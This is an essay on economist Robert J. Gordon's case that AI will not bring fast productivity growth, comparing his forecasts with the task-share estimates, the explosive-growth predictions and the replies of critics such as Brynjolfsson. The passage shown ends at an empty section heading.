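# Robert J. Gordon's case that AI will not restore fast productivity growth

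## Gordon's argument that the great inventions cannot be repeated

Robert J. Gordon, an American macroeconomist, argues that the fast productivity growth of the mid-20th century was a one-time event. He says that inventions of the late 19th century, especially electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed American life between 1870 and 1970 more than any later technology has. Computers and the internet produced a smaller and much shorter burst of growth, and Gordon does not expect artificial intelligence to do better. His fullest statement of the argument is *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a history of the US standard of living since the Civil War that ends with a forecast to 2040.

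Gordon took his doctorate at MIT in 1967 under Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s founded modern growth theory, and has taught at Northwestern University since 1973. He devoted much of his career to measurement. In *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices* (1990), he argued that official price indexes overstated inflation because they missed improvements in the quality of cars, appliances and computers. From 1995 to 1997 he sat on the Boskin Commission, which examined the same problem in the US consumer price index. Critics object that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology, but Gordon himself spent decades documenting that problem.

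### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machines, because they have more schooling, or because someone has found a better way to produce things. Economists try to isolate the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth left over after they count the growth of labor and capital. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, writes the standard relation as

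y = m + bh + (1 − b)k

where y, h and k are the growth rates of output, hours and capital, m is TFP growth, and b is the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1 percent. Subtracting h from both sides gives the growth of output per hour:

y − h = m + (1 − b)(k − h)

The last term is "capital deepening", the contribution of more capital per hour of work. Suppose output grows 3 percent in a year, hours 1 percent and capital 4 percent, and 1 − b is one-third, the value Gordon treats as typical. Output per hour then grows 2 percent and capital per hour grows 3 percent. Capital deepening contributes a third of that 3 percent, or 1 percentage point, to the growth in output per hour, and TFP growth contributes the other point.

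In later work Gordon also takes out the contribution of rising education. He considers what remains the best available proxy for innovation, though it also includes any error in the other terms. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), he also treats capital deepening as a side effect of innovation. The economist Evsey Domar remarked in 1961 that without new technology, firms would only be piling wooden plows on top of wooden plows. On this view labor productivity has two underlying sources, innovation and education, which is why Gordon often uses plain output per hour to compare technological eras.

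### Inventions that could happen only once

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) treats growth as a series of discrete inventions, each followed by a long run of improvements that eventually use up the potential of the original idea, whereas most economists since Solow have treated it as a continuous process. Output per person in Britain grew only about 0.2 percent a year from 1300 to 1700. Rapid growth began after that, and Gordon sees no guarantee that it will continue forever.

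Gordon next argues that some inventions matter far more than others and that the most important ones arrived together. He sorts the great inventions into five groups: electricity; the internal combustion engine; running water, indoor plumbing and central heating; petroleum, chemicals and pharmaceuticals; and the telephone, phonograph, radio and motion picture. Thomas Edison's light bulb and Karl Benz's engine date from the same three months of 1879. A North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and by 1930 running water had ended that work in urban America. Motor vehicles went from practically none in 1900 to 89 for every 100 households in 1929. Gordon considers television, air conditioning, jet travel and the interstate highways to be later products of the same inventions, and he thinks their main benefits had been realized by about 1970.

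Gordon's argument depends mostly on the premise that many of these changes cannot recur. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 by 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. The United States went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Indoor temperatures once ranged from freezing to stifling and now stay near 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year. Gordon identifies two limits on such changes. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so a fully electrified country cannot electrify again, and some quantities, such as infant mortality, cannot fall below zero.

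For the final premise, Gordon (2016) describes progress since 1970 in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* as mainly limited to the narrow area of entertainment, communication and information processing. Food, clothing, shelter, transportation, health and working conditions kept improving, but more slowly.

These limits are real and show that the old dimensions of improvement are nearly exhausted, but they do not rule out new ones, as Gordon's conclusion requires. Gordon concedes this when he warns against predicting an end to innovation and lists past pessimists who were badly wrong. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he writes that the changes of 1870–1970 "may never be rivaled". Commenting on Gordon's book, the economist Daron Acemoglu complained that Gordon treats innovation as "manna from heaven" (quoted in *Tech Slowdown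 Threatens the American Dream*, 2016, a Daily Quiddity repost of an MIT Technology Review article). Gordon replied to a related criticism from Acemoglu and two co-authors that the inventions of the 1870s and 1880s were a spontaneous response to technological opportunity, not a product of changing institutions. If so, his theory gives little reason either to expect another such cluster or to rule one out, and his case has to rest on the record since 1970.

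### One big wave

That record, in the book's figures for TFP, looks like this:

| Period | TFP growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | about 0.65 |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

The figure for 1890–1920 is inferred from Gordon's statement that TFP grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the eras before and after. The three later periods average 0.64 percent, which agrees with Gordon's (2016) London lecture, *The Current Growth Slowdown from the Perspective of the Special Century*, where he put the rate after 1970 at barely a third of the 1920–70 rate. Labor productivity growth also rose and then fell, though less sharply, from 1.50 percent a year in 1890–1920 to 2.82 in 1920–70 and 1.62 in 1970–2014. Education and capital deepening contributed roughly the same amount in each era, so TFP accounted for almost all the extra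 growth in 1920–70.

Gordon calls this pattern "one big wave". If slow productivity growth is usual, the fast growth before 1972 needs explaining, and Gordon attributes it to the great inventions. Economists had instead spent two decades trying to explain why growth slowed after 1972, looking at energy prices, infrastructure and much else. Gordon acknowledged in the 2000 paper that the wave metaphor is flawed because waves repeat themselves.

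The economic historian Nicholas Crafts agrees with Gordon that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but disputes part of his explanation. Gordon had credited part of the peak to the New Deal, when unions and higher wages pushed firms to economize on labor, and part to learning by doing in the war factories. Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a review article that shares its title with Gordon's book, finds the story of a wartime "great leap forward" unpersuasive, and points to wartime declines in private research and in publications on new technology. Gordon stood by his account, noting that the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945. The dispute matters for Gordon's larger thesis because, to the extent that depression-era policy and war production made the peak so high, the great inventions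 did not do it alone, and a later technology would need to contribute somewhat less to match them.

### Where computers fit

In 2000, at the height of enthusiasm for the "New Economy" of the internet and ever cheaper computing, Gordon first compared computers with the great inventions. Output per hour in private business had grown 2.82 percent a year since late 1995. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of this to the boom itself, because productivity tends to rise temporarily when output runs ahead of its trend. The remaining 2.28 percent was 0.81 points faster than the 1972–95 trend. Changes in price measurement and labor quality explained about 0.19 points of that speedup, and computers explained the other 0.62. Heavy investment in computers contributed 0.33 of those 0.62 points, and faster TFP growth in the industries that made computers and their chips contributed the rest. This left none of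 the speedup to be explained by better methods in the businesses that used computers. When Gordon removed durable manufacturing from the data, he found that TFP growth in the other 88 percent of the economy had slowed.

His explanation was diminishing returns. The price of computing power fell by about 19 percent a year from 1961 to 1999, and buyers put it to less and less valuable uses because the human time available to work with it stayed fixed. Gordon's computer had 100 times the memory and 60 times the speed of the one he bought in 1983, but he could not type or think any faster. The big gain from word processing had come at the start, when it ended the need for retyping.

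He also proposed a test of whether the web was a truly great invention. If it was, it should have made people want more computing at any given price, so purchases should have risen faster relative to the fall in price. Instead, a 1 percent fall in price went with a 1.96 percent rise in quantity in 1972–87, but only 1.19 percent in 1987–95 and 1.11 percent in 1995–99. He added that much of what people did online replaced or duplicated something they already did. Catalog companies, for example, built websites but kept mailing catalogs. Some of the investment only defended market share, as when Barnes & Noble built an online shop because Amazon had one.

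The economist Paul David had suggested that computers, like electric motors before them, would take decades to show their benefits. Gordon answered that early electric motors were expensive and worked badly, while computers had worked reliably from the beginning and had been in commercial use for almost 50 years. He thought their greatest benefits were probably "a decade or more in the past".

The argument from fixed human time depends on a person operating the machine. Gordon made this explicit when he wrote that trucks "will always need at least one driver". The argument works well for faster word processors but is much weaker for a machine that does the work unattended, which is why AI is a harder case for Gordon than the internet was.

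Productivity growth stayed high for several years after the paper appeared. By Gordon's later count, output per hour in the whole economy grew 1.4 percent a year in 1972–96, 2.5 percent in 1996–2004 and 1.3 percent in 2004–12. In 2014 he accepted the finding of Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that firms needed time to learn to use what they had bought in the late 1990s, a version of David's delay that lasted years rather than decades. Brynjolfsson, an economist of information technology, later bet against Gordon on growth. By 2014 Gordon's main point was that the revival had ended quickly. Screens had replaced card catalogs, filing cabinets and paper parts lists, mostly by 2005, and that change too could happen only once. The great inventions had sustained fast growth for 81 years, compared with eight for information and communication technology (ICT). Gordon calculated that output per hour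 in 2012 was $53.90 after the revival, compared with $49.60 if the 1972–96 trend had continued and $83.20 if the 1948–72 trend had continued. ICT had therefore offset about 13 percent of the loss from the slowdown after 1972.

An independent Federal Reserve table, built on John Fernald's estimates, supports Gordon's claim that the revival was brief more than his claim that it was weak. It puts innovation's contribution to labor productivity growth at 2.08 points a year in 1948–73, 0.53 in 1974–95, 1.80 in 1996–2003 and 0.50 in 2004–16. On these estimates, ICT came close to the postwar pace for eight years. Gordon's rate of 1.03 percent falls much further short of his 1.89, partly because he averages over a longer window that begins before the surge.

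For general audiences, Gordon used a thought experiment instead of the accounting. They could keep the electronics of 2002 along with running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since 2002 but give up the plumbing. Audiences laughed, because nobody would give up the plumbing. The experiment is vivid, but it compares ten years of gadgets with an invention that took about forty years to spread through American cities. It also measures how much people value a thing rather than how much it adds to output per hour.

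Europe had access to the same technology but saw no comparable revival. In a 2010 paper, Gordon described European productivity as catching up with America's until 1995 and falling back afterwards. To explain the difference, Gordon and Hassan Sayed compared the United States with ten Western European countries, industry by industry, in *Transatlantic Technologies* (2020). They found that Europe invested too little in ICT, gained less efficiency from the ICT it bought, and fell short in certain industries, including ICT production, finance, and retail and wholesale trade. They traced most of the American revival to computer hardware and to market services that used ICT intensively. The services result is hard to reconcile with Gordon's 2000 paper, which found no gain outside durable manufacturing. Productivity growth slowed in both regions after 2005, which Gordon and Sayed took as evidence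 that the benefits of ICT were temporary.

### The exercise in subtraction

The 2012 paper drew wide attention for its figure of 0.2 percent annual growth for the bottom 99 percent of Americans. Gordon reached it by what he called an "exercise in subtraction". He began with 1.8 percent, the growth rate of real GDP per person in 1987–2007, and subtracted nothing for slower innovation. He thought this generous, since those two decades included the internet boom. He then subtracted six "headwinds", forces other than innovation that hold back income.

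Retiring baby boomers reduce the hours worked per person, which lowers growth to 1.6 percent, and educational attainment no longer rises as it used to, which lowers it to 1.4 percent. Inequality has the largest effect, lowering growth to 0.9 percent, because incomes of the bottom 99 percent had been growing about half a point more slowly than the average. Competition from cheap foreign labor then lowers growth to 0.7 percent, higher energy taxes to 0.5 percent, and the repayment of household and government debt to 0.2 percent. This last figure measures growth in the consumption of the bottom 99 percent rather than in GDP per person.

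In 2014 Gordon restated the forecast in terms of disposable income and rearranged the steps.

| Step | 2012 paper | 2014 restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting growth rate | 1.8 (1987–2007) | 2.0 (1891–2007) |
| Demography | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Education | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Globalization | −0.2 | no number |
| Energy and environment | −0.2 | no number |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.2 |
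| Slower innovation | none | −0.6 |
| Result | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Gordon kept demography, education, inequality and debt, though he now counted only government debt. He dropped globalization because it was hard to separate from inequality. He also dropped climate, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that 3 degrees of warming over 70 years would lower world GDP per person by about 2.5 percent, or less than 0.04 percentage points a year. He added a subtraction of 0.6 percentage points for innovation, the difference between annual labor productivity growth over 1891–2007 (2.2 percent) and since 1972 (1.6 percent). Gordon insisted that he did not need to predict that innovation would falter, because the slowdown had already happened four decades earlier.

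The final figure deserves little trust as an estimate, and the individual subtractions behind it are more informative. Gordon said in 2012 that he had picked 0.2 percent for "shock value", because it matched British growth before 1700, and that the exact numbers did not matter. Two years later he reached the same 0.2 percent from a different starting point and by different steps, and this time called it a prediction. The book's version ends at 0.3 percent, for the disposable income of the median person.

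These are forecasts of potential output, meaning what the economy can produce at full employment. Here Gordon differs from Larry Summers, the Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary who revived the term "secular stagnation" in 2013. Summers argued that demand is too weak because people want to save more than firms want to invest, even at very low interest rates, so output falls short of potential. Gordon uses the term for slow growth in potential output itself, and in his London lecture he named slowing productivity growth as the primary source. Public spending can make up for weak demand, but it does not supply new inventions. Both could be right, since slow growth gives firms less reason to invest.

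Innovation accounts for 0.6 of the 1.8 points that separate 2.0 from 0.2 in the 2014 version. The other two-thirds comes from retirement, schooling, inequality and debt, and Gordon could be right about those and wrong about technology. The most relevant figure for judging AI is therefore his forecast for labor productivity, before he subtracts anything for retirement, inequality or taxes. He put it at 1.3 percent a year in 2014 and 1.2 percent in the book, but he calculated the two figures differently. In 2014 he took average growth over the whole period 1972–2012, 1.59 percent, and subtracted 0.27 for education. For the book he started from 1.38 percent, the average for 1970–94 and 2004–15, and subtracted 0.18. He left out 1994–2004, when output per hour grew 2.26 percent a year, as a decade unlikely to be repeated. Including it raises the average since 1970 to 1.62 percent, about a quarter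 of a point higher. By leaving it out, Gordon assumes that nothing invented before 2040 will raise productivity growth as much as the web and the networked computer did, even for ten years.

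## What Gordon says about robots, generative AI and explosive growth

Gordon defended that assumption in 2014 by going through the inventions that optimists then expected. Critics had told him that nobody can foresee future technology, including Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Northwestern colleague who thinks economic historians should not make predictions at all. Gordon answered that people have often predicted technology correctly, sometimes 50 or 100 years ahead. In 1863 Jules Verne imagined a Paris of 1960 with gas-engined cars and trains on overhead viaducts. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted that cars would become cheaper than horses and that newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China within an hour. The New York World's Fair of 1939–40 missed the computer, but in 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described machines that learn from experience.

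Gordon chose these examples knowing how the forecasts had turned out. The same magazine page also predicted strawberries the size of baseballs. He mentions several such failures but does not count them, so his examples show that some forecasts succeed but not how a reader in 2014 could have identified which ones would. The better part of his argument does not depend on identifying them. He took the optimists' list of predicted advances, granted that much of it would arrive, and asked how much it would be worth.

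### The 2014 list

The press was then excited about Baxter, a $25,000 robot that could do a worker's job as long as it stood in one place. Gordon noted that General Motors had introduced industrial robots in 1961. Robots, he wrote, "can think but can't walk, or they can walk but can't think". A UPS driver drives the truck, finds the package and remembers where each customer wants it left. Gordon expected robots to combine such skills eventually, but to replace many workers in services or construction only after "a long and gradual process". Manufacturing, where robots already worked, made up 8 percent of American employment. He thought 3-D printing suited one-off items such as dental crowns but lacked the economies of the assembly line.

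He put driverless vehicles last. A commuter in a driverless car still has to sit in the car, he argued, and gains only the chance to read e-mail. He conceded that driverless trucks could raise productivity, retreating from his claim in 2000 that trucks would always need a driver. But he added that driving is only half of what truck drivers do, since they also unload the goods and often put them on the shelves. His argument about cars leaves out taxis, where the technology would save the driver's whole working day.

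On medicine, Gordon pointed out that life expectancy rose twice as fast in the first half of the 20th century as in the second. Drug research was costing more and producing fewer major drugs. He also expected medicine to make faster progress against physical disease than against dementia, so more old people would need years of care.

The last technology was "big data", which Gordon noted that enthusiasts sometimes called artificial intelligence. He considered most of it a zero-sum game, because companies used it mainly for marketing. If one airline analyzes its frequent flyers to win customers from another, the other buys more analysis to win them back. The computers were also not very good at this work. JetBlue employed 25 people to watch its seat-pricing software, and they constantly had to override it.

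This last item has aged worst. Gordon meant his list to cover the next few decades, but it contained nothing like ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released less than nine years later. He had in mind software that sorts customer records. A single language model now drafts contracts, writes programs and answers customers' questions, so his statement that machines are mentally limited to narrow tasks no longer holds. The omission also weakens his claim about forecasting, especially since he had quoted Wiener on learning machines as an example of foresight. It does not refute his productivity forecast, which depends on how much such a machine adds to output per hour. But after 2014 he could no longer rely on machines being stupid, and he based more of his case on physical work and the slow pace of change.

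### Replacing workers slowly

Gordon already emphasized physical work when the book came out. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, quoted him as saying that teaching machines to do something like folding laundry is "almost impossible".

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in 2013 that computers could take over 47 percent of American jobs, perhaps within 20 years. In a June 2017 radio debate with Mokyr, which Knowledge at Wharton transcribed, Gordon said that nothing Frey and Osborne predicted had happened yet. Regulators had not moved to let airliners fly with one pilot, people still handled almost every house sale, and online shopping was only 8 percent of retail trade. He told audiences that slow growth was good news for jobs because an economy that still needs workers will keep hiring them.

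Four years is a short test of a 20-year forecast, but Frey has since come closer to Gordon's view of productivity. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) argues that the economy would be fortunate to get even another short boom like that of the late 1990s. He thinks AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, not that the technology is weak.

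Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, addressed a puzzle that seemed to weaken his case. The government was issuing patents faster in 2006–16 than in earlier decades, yet output per hour grew only 0.97 percent a year, down from 1.75 percent in 1970–2006. He again attributed the slowdown to the maturity of the digital revolution, and also to researchers' declining productivity and diminishing returns in drug development. He called the effect of robots and AI "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries.

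This seems right about 2006–16, but it is weak evidence about later AI, which could not have affected productivity before it existed.

By 2021 Gordon was treating AI's slow pace as a reason in itself to doubt that it would bring fast productivity growth. In an interview with the economist Leo Feler, *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of American Growth* (2021), he said that AI had developed step by step for at least 25 years. His examples included speech recognition, automatic translation, telephone customer service, legal searches and the reading of X-rays. He thought these advances would add up, but doubted that a "night-and-day revolution" was coming. He expected more from working at home, which he thought could give productivity growth a sizeable jump.

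Earlier in the same interview, Gordon said that electricity took about 40 years, from 1880 to 1920, to begin to show its effects, and that "a complete transformation" followed. AI's 25 years of modest results are therefore consistent with the early history of electricity, his own best example of a revolutionary technology. They are equally consistent with AI's effects remaining modest permanently.

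### Chatbots and the goods that people make

A year after ChatGPT appeared, Gordon discussed it on the unSILOed Podcast, in *Measuring Labor Productivity feat. Robert J. Gordon* (2023). He divided workers into three groups and began with those who produce goods in mines, on farms and in factories. He said these workers make "objects with other objects" rather than text or images. He expected ChatGPT to affect them only slightly, much less than earlier automation had.

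This is probably true, but it barely limits how many workers AI could affect. In 2014 Gordon argued that factory robots could not matter much because manufacturing was so small. If factories employ 8 percent of workers, and mines and farms even fewer, a technology that affects none of these sectors can still affect most of the workforce. AI's reach depends more on how much service work is physical, like the delivery rounds and baggage handling he described in 2014.

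In March 2025 Gordon told the radio program Marketplace, in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, that AI is "not going to be a revolution". He accepted that it would raise productivity, but not in the way electricity or computers had. He doubted that AI can currently automate a large enough share of tasks to affect the whole economy, but added that he would be happy if AI surprised him.

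### The task-share formula

Gordon's doubt about tasks is his most testable argument, because economists have a formula to estimate the productivity gain. They multiply the share of the economy that a technology affects by the average cost saving there. If AI cuts costs by 25 percent in 40 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.25 × 0.40, or about 10 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth.

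In practice the share depends on how many tasks AI could do and on the portion of them that firms could profitably hand over to it. The percentage saved on labor also has to be scaled down, because labor is only part of total cost. Two 2024 papers by other economists, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, estimated these numbers for the following ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* presents the two sets of estimates side by side.

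| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Portion of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the results differ by a factor of ten. Most of the gap comes from the first two rows, which together imply that AI takes over less than 5 percent of the economy in Acemoglu's estimate and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. They disagree much less about how well AI works where firms use it.

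By Gordon's figures, TFP grew about 0.6 points a year faster in the computer revival of 1994–2004 than in the decade after it. Acemoglu's estimate would hardly show in the statistics. Aghion and Bunel's would amount to a second computer revival, which Gordon's forecast to 2040 rules out. A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues has three scenarios for the six years to 2030, which by the Stone Center's calculation add 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. The highest would by itself exceed the 1.89 percent a year that Gordon found for 1920–70. Whether the formula supports Gordon or his critics therefore depends on the share used.

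The share of the economy that AI affects is also not fixed. According to Marketplace, Gordon used the word "currently" in 2025, and an estimate based on what AI can do this year goes out of date when AI can do more. If AI spread to another 4 percent of the economy every year, again saving 25 percent, productivity growth would be 1 percentage point higher for as long as this continued. That could last at most 25 years, because AI would then have reached the whole economy. Gordon has made this point before, that a share cannot exceed 100 percent, but the saving on each task could still grow after that.

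Firms' use of AI has grown more slowly than its capabilities. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that adoption was rising rapidly but most firms used AI only lightly or not at all. This supports what Gordon wrote in 2018 about slow replacement. It also means that most of any gain from AI has yet to arrive, and the size of that gain depends on capabilities he had mostly underestimated.

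### Growth of 10 percent a year or more

Some people in the AI industry expect growth far above these estimates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could raise economic growth to about 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

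Gordon's 2014 paper comes close to a reply. Optimists were extrapolating from Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and he objected that no economy has ever grown by hundreds or thousands of percent a year. This objection is stronger against Douglas than against Amodei, whose numbers are much lower. It also relies only on past growth, and the same reasoning in Britain before 1700 would have ruled out the 2 percent a year that Americans later came to expect. Gordon also complained that the optimists gave no dates or numbers, only "a haze of incantations about artificial intelligence", but Amodei and Aschenbrenner have since given numbers.

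Neither remark deals with why growth might explode. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain the reasoning with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Like Gordon, they treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation, in their case one at least 200 years old. Output in the model is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology, and α reflects the share and importance of the tasks that machines do. If people keep investing a constant fraction of output, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 percent and α at one-third, growth is 1.5 percent. With α at two-thirds it is 3 percent, and at nine-tenths it is 10 percent. Machines help to make more machines, and the limited number of workers holds production back less and less.

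But automation continued throughout the 20th century without growth rates or capital's share of income rising in this way. Aghion and colleagues explain this with Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very productive, its goods get cheap and its share of GDP often falls, as happened to agriculture. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". They show that this dependence can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates research.

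A simple calculation shows how much the forecasts require of AI. Suppose that people buy everything in fixed proportions, that the number of workers and machines stays the same, and that AI does part of the economy's work at no cost. The workers and machines it replaces move to the remaining work. If AI does half the work, output doubles.

| Growth a year, for ten years | Output after ten years | Share of the economy AI must do for nothing |
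|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 39% |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 61% |
| 15% | 4.0 times | 75% |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 93% |

Building more machines or making discoveries faster would lower these shares. Even so, Aschenbrenner's figure would require AI to do nearly all work within a decade, including physical work such as deliveries and laundry. Gordon's doubts about robots therefore matter more for that figure than for a gain of 1 point a year, which AI could produce from office work alone.

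In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) make a fuller case against double-digit growth without sharing Gordon's view of the technology. They think the explosion in AI's capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and they accept that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits. They advise thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years seems like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, a country becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

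In their view, double-digit growth requires five conditions together. First, automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of turning to personal services or to goods that need scarce materials. Third, someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Fourth, AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Fifth, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology grows explosively. The cyberattacks look more like a risk than a precondition, since an economy could suffer many and still grow fast. The first two conditions seem the most important to the argument, and they are the closest to Gordon's case.

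He had made a version of the second in 2014, when he wrote that as data becomes free, its growth loses any connection with the growth of output per hour. His remarks on robots and truck drivers suggest that he would doubt the first as well, though this is an inference from what he wrote about earlier technology. The inference also does not cover the fifth condition, because AI might reverse the falling productivity of researchers that he described in 2018.

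Moll and Imas agree with Gordon only in doubting the highest growth forecasts. They consider 4–5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the most extreme of its three scenarios. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth at their baseline would win them the bet, but it would still be about five times the 0.9 percent a year that Gordon forecast in 2014 for output per person.

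## Replies from Brynjolfsson, Mokyr and others, and Gordon's answers

Gordon takes the slow growth since 2004 as evidence that the digital revolution has already produced most of its gains. Most of the economists who have argued with him dispute this inference, although they do not expect growth of 10 percent a year either. They think that the larger gains are still to come, or that official statistics miss them.

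### Gains that come late

Gordon and Brynjolfsson argued the point at the TED conference in Long Beach, California, in February 2013. In *The death of innovation, the end of growth* (2013), Gordon laid out his headwinds and said that only inventions as important as those of the past 150 years could overcome them. According to MacSurfer's *Your iPhone or Your Toilet* (2013), he predicted of those earlier inventions that "we are not going to match them".

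In *The key to growth?*, Brynjolfsson (2013) answered Gordon with electricity, Gordon's own best example. American factories began installing electric motors about 120 years before the talk, but Brynjolfsson said their productivity then failed to rise for 30 years. The first managers put a motor where the steam engine had been. The next generation redesigned the factory around electricity, and productivity often doubled or tripled. Brynjolfsson called electricity a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that leads to further inventions, and said the computer is today's equivalent. In the transcript on VoiceTube, he gives it "at least a century" to have its full effect.

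He also rejected the idea that inventions get used up, arguing that each innovation is a building block for others. One of his undergraduates built an app in a few weeks that reached 1.3 million users, because he could build it on Facebook, which ran on the web, which ran on the internet. This argument is compatible with Gordon's point that a country can electrify only once, since people can still build new things on electricity. But the number of people who use an app doesn't show how much it adds to output per hour.

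In the debate that followed, Gordon asked whether one machine could do the variety of things a person does, such as fly from Boston to Long Beach and give a talk. Brynjolfsson answered that machines are most useful when they solve problems differently from people. MacSurfer reports that the audience then chose indoor plumbing over the internet by 60 to 40, and that far more people expected progress to speed up than to slow down. The audience's two answers are consistent, because plumbing can matter more than the internet even if future inventions are better than both.

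That June, *The Economist* held an online debate on whether technological change is accelerating. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2013) lists Brynjolfsson's co-author, Andrew McAfee of MIT, on the optimistic side and Gordon on the other. Gordon says he lost the vote by 71 to 29 percent. In 2014 he objected that if technological change were accelerating, innovation would have raised productivity faster in 2003–13 than in the decade before. Official figures show that it raised productivity more slowly.

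Gordon answers the argument from delay by saying that the wait ended by about 2005, when firms had learned to use the computers of the 1990s. Popely (2016) quotes him as calling what remained "mainly a consumer revolution rather than a business revolution". Output per hour grew only 0.75 percent a year between early 2010 and late 2013, while smartphones and tablets were spreading. Northwestern's economics department had as many staff in 2013 as in 2002, and they did the same work. Gordon also pointed out that ICT equipment of a given performance became 15 percent cheaper in 1998, but only about 1 percent cheaper in 2012.

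The evidence from prices looks weaker now. In a 2026 review article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and fellow economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve calculate that computation on graphics chips became about 24 percent cheaper every year from 2007 to 2024. These chips are only one kind of ICT equipment, but AI depends on them.

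Gordon's evidence about smartphones is stronger. It is relevant to AI if AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, as Gordon tends to treat it, but not if AI is a new general-purpose technology with its own delay before productivity gains.

### Four explanations of slow growth

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, argued for a delay of this second kind. They set out to explain why US labor productivity growth had dropped from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–16 even though AI was improving quickly. The error rate of the best image-recognition systems, for example, fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to less than 5 percent in 2016, about the human level.

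The first explanation is false hopes. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. This explanation is closest to Gordon's view, though the paper cites him only as a pessimist about growth. The second is mismeasurement. The third is that a few firms capture the gains and waste much of them fighting over them, as in online advertising. This resembles Gordon's complaint about airlines and their customer data. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer the fourth explanation, delay, because it means the high hopes and the poor statistics could both be correct.

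They give two reasons for the delay. First, firms need time to build up enough of the new equipment. At least half of American factories had no electric power until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current began. Second, firms have to work out new methods for using the equipment. In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, the benefits of firms' computer investments peaked after about seven years. Online shopping made up 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999 and took nearly two decades to approach 10 percent. Gordon used almost the same figure in 2017 to show how little the internet had changed retail work. Slow adoption supports both sides, since it explains why the gains have not come but leaves open how large they will be.

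The paper also challenges Gordon's practice of forecasting from past averages. Using US data since 1948, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared labor productivity growth in each ten-year period with growth in the ten years before it. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than 0.1 extra points in the next, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After a decade of 1.3 percent growth, their equation predicts about 2.1 percent for the next decade, well above Gordon's forecast of 1.2. However, the test is weak because its 50 observations are overlapping periods from less than seven decades of data, and Gordon averages over more than 40 years, not ten. It shows that slow growth in one decade is poor evidence of slow growth in the next, but it gives no technological reason to expect fast growth.

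As evidence, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compare computers with electric motors and combustion engines. After those arrived, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, quickly from 1915 to 1924, slowly again until 1932, and then by 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. Productivity in the computer era had followed a similar course through the second slowdown. If the parallel holds, a second revival will follow the one of 1996–2004. But this is a single precedent, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee another revival. Gordon also credits some of the growth of the 1930s to unions and higher wages.

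### The J-curve

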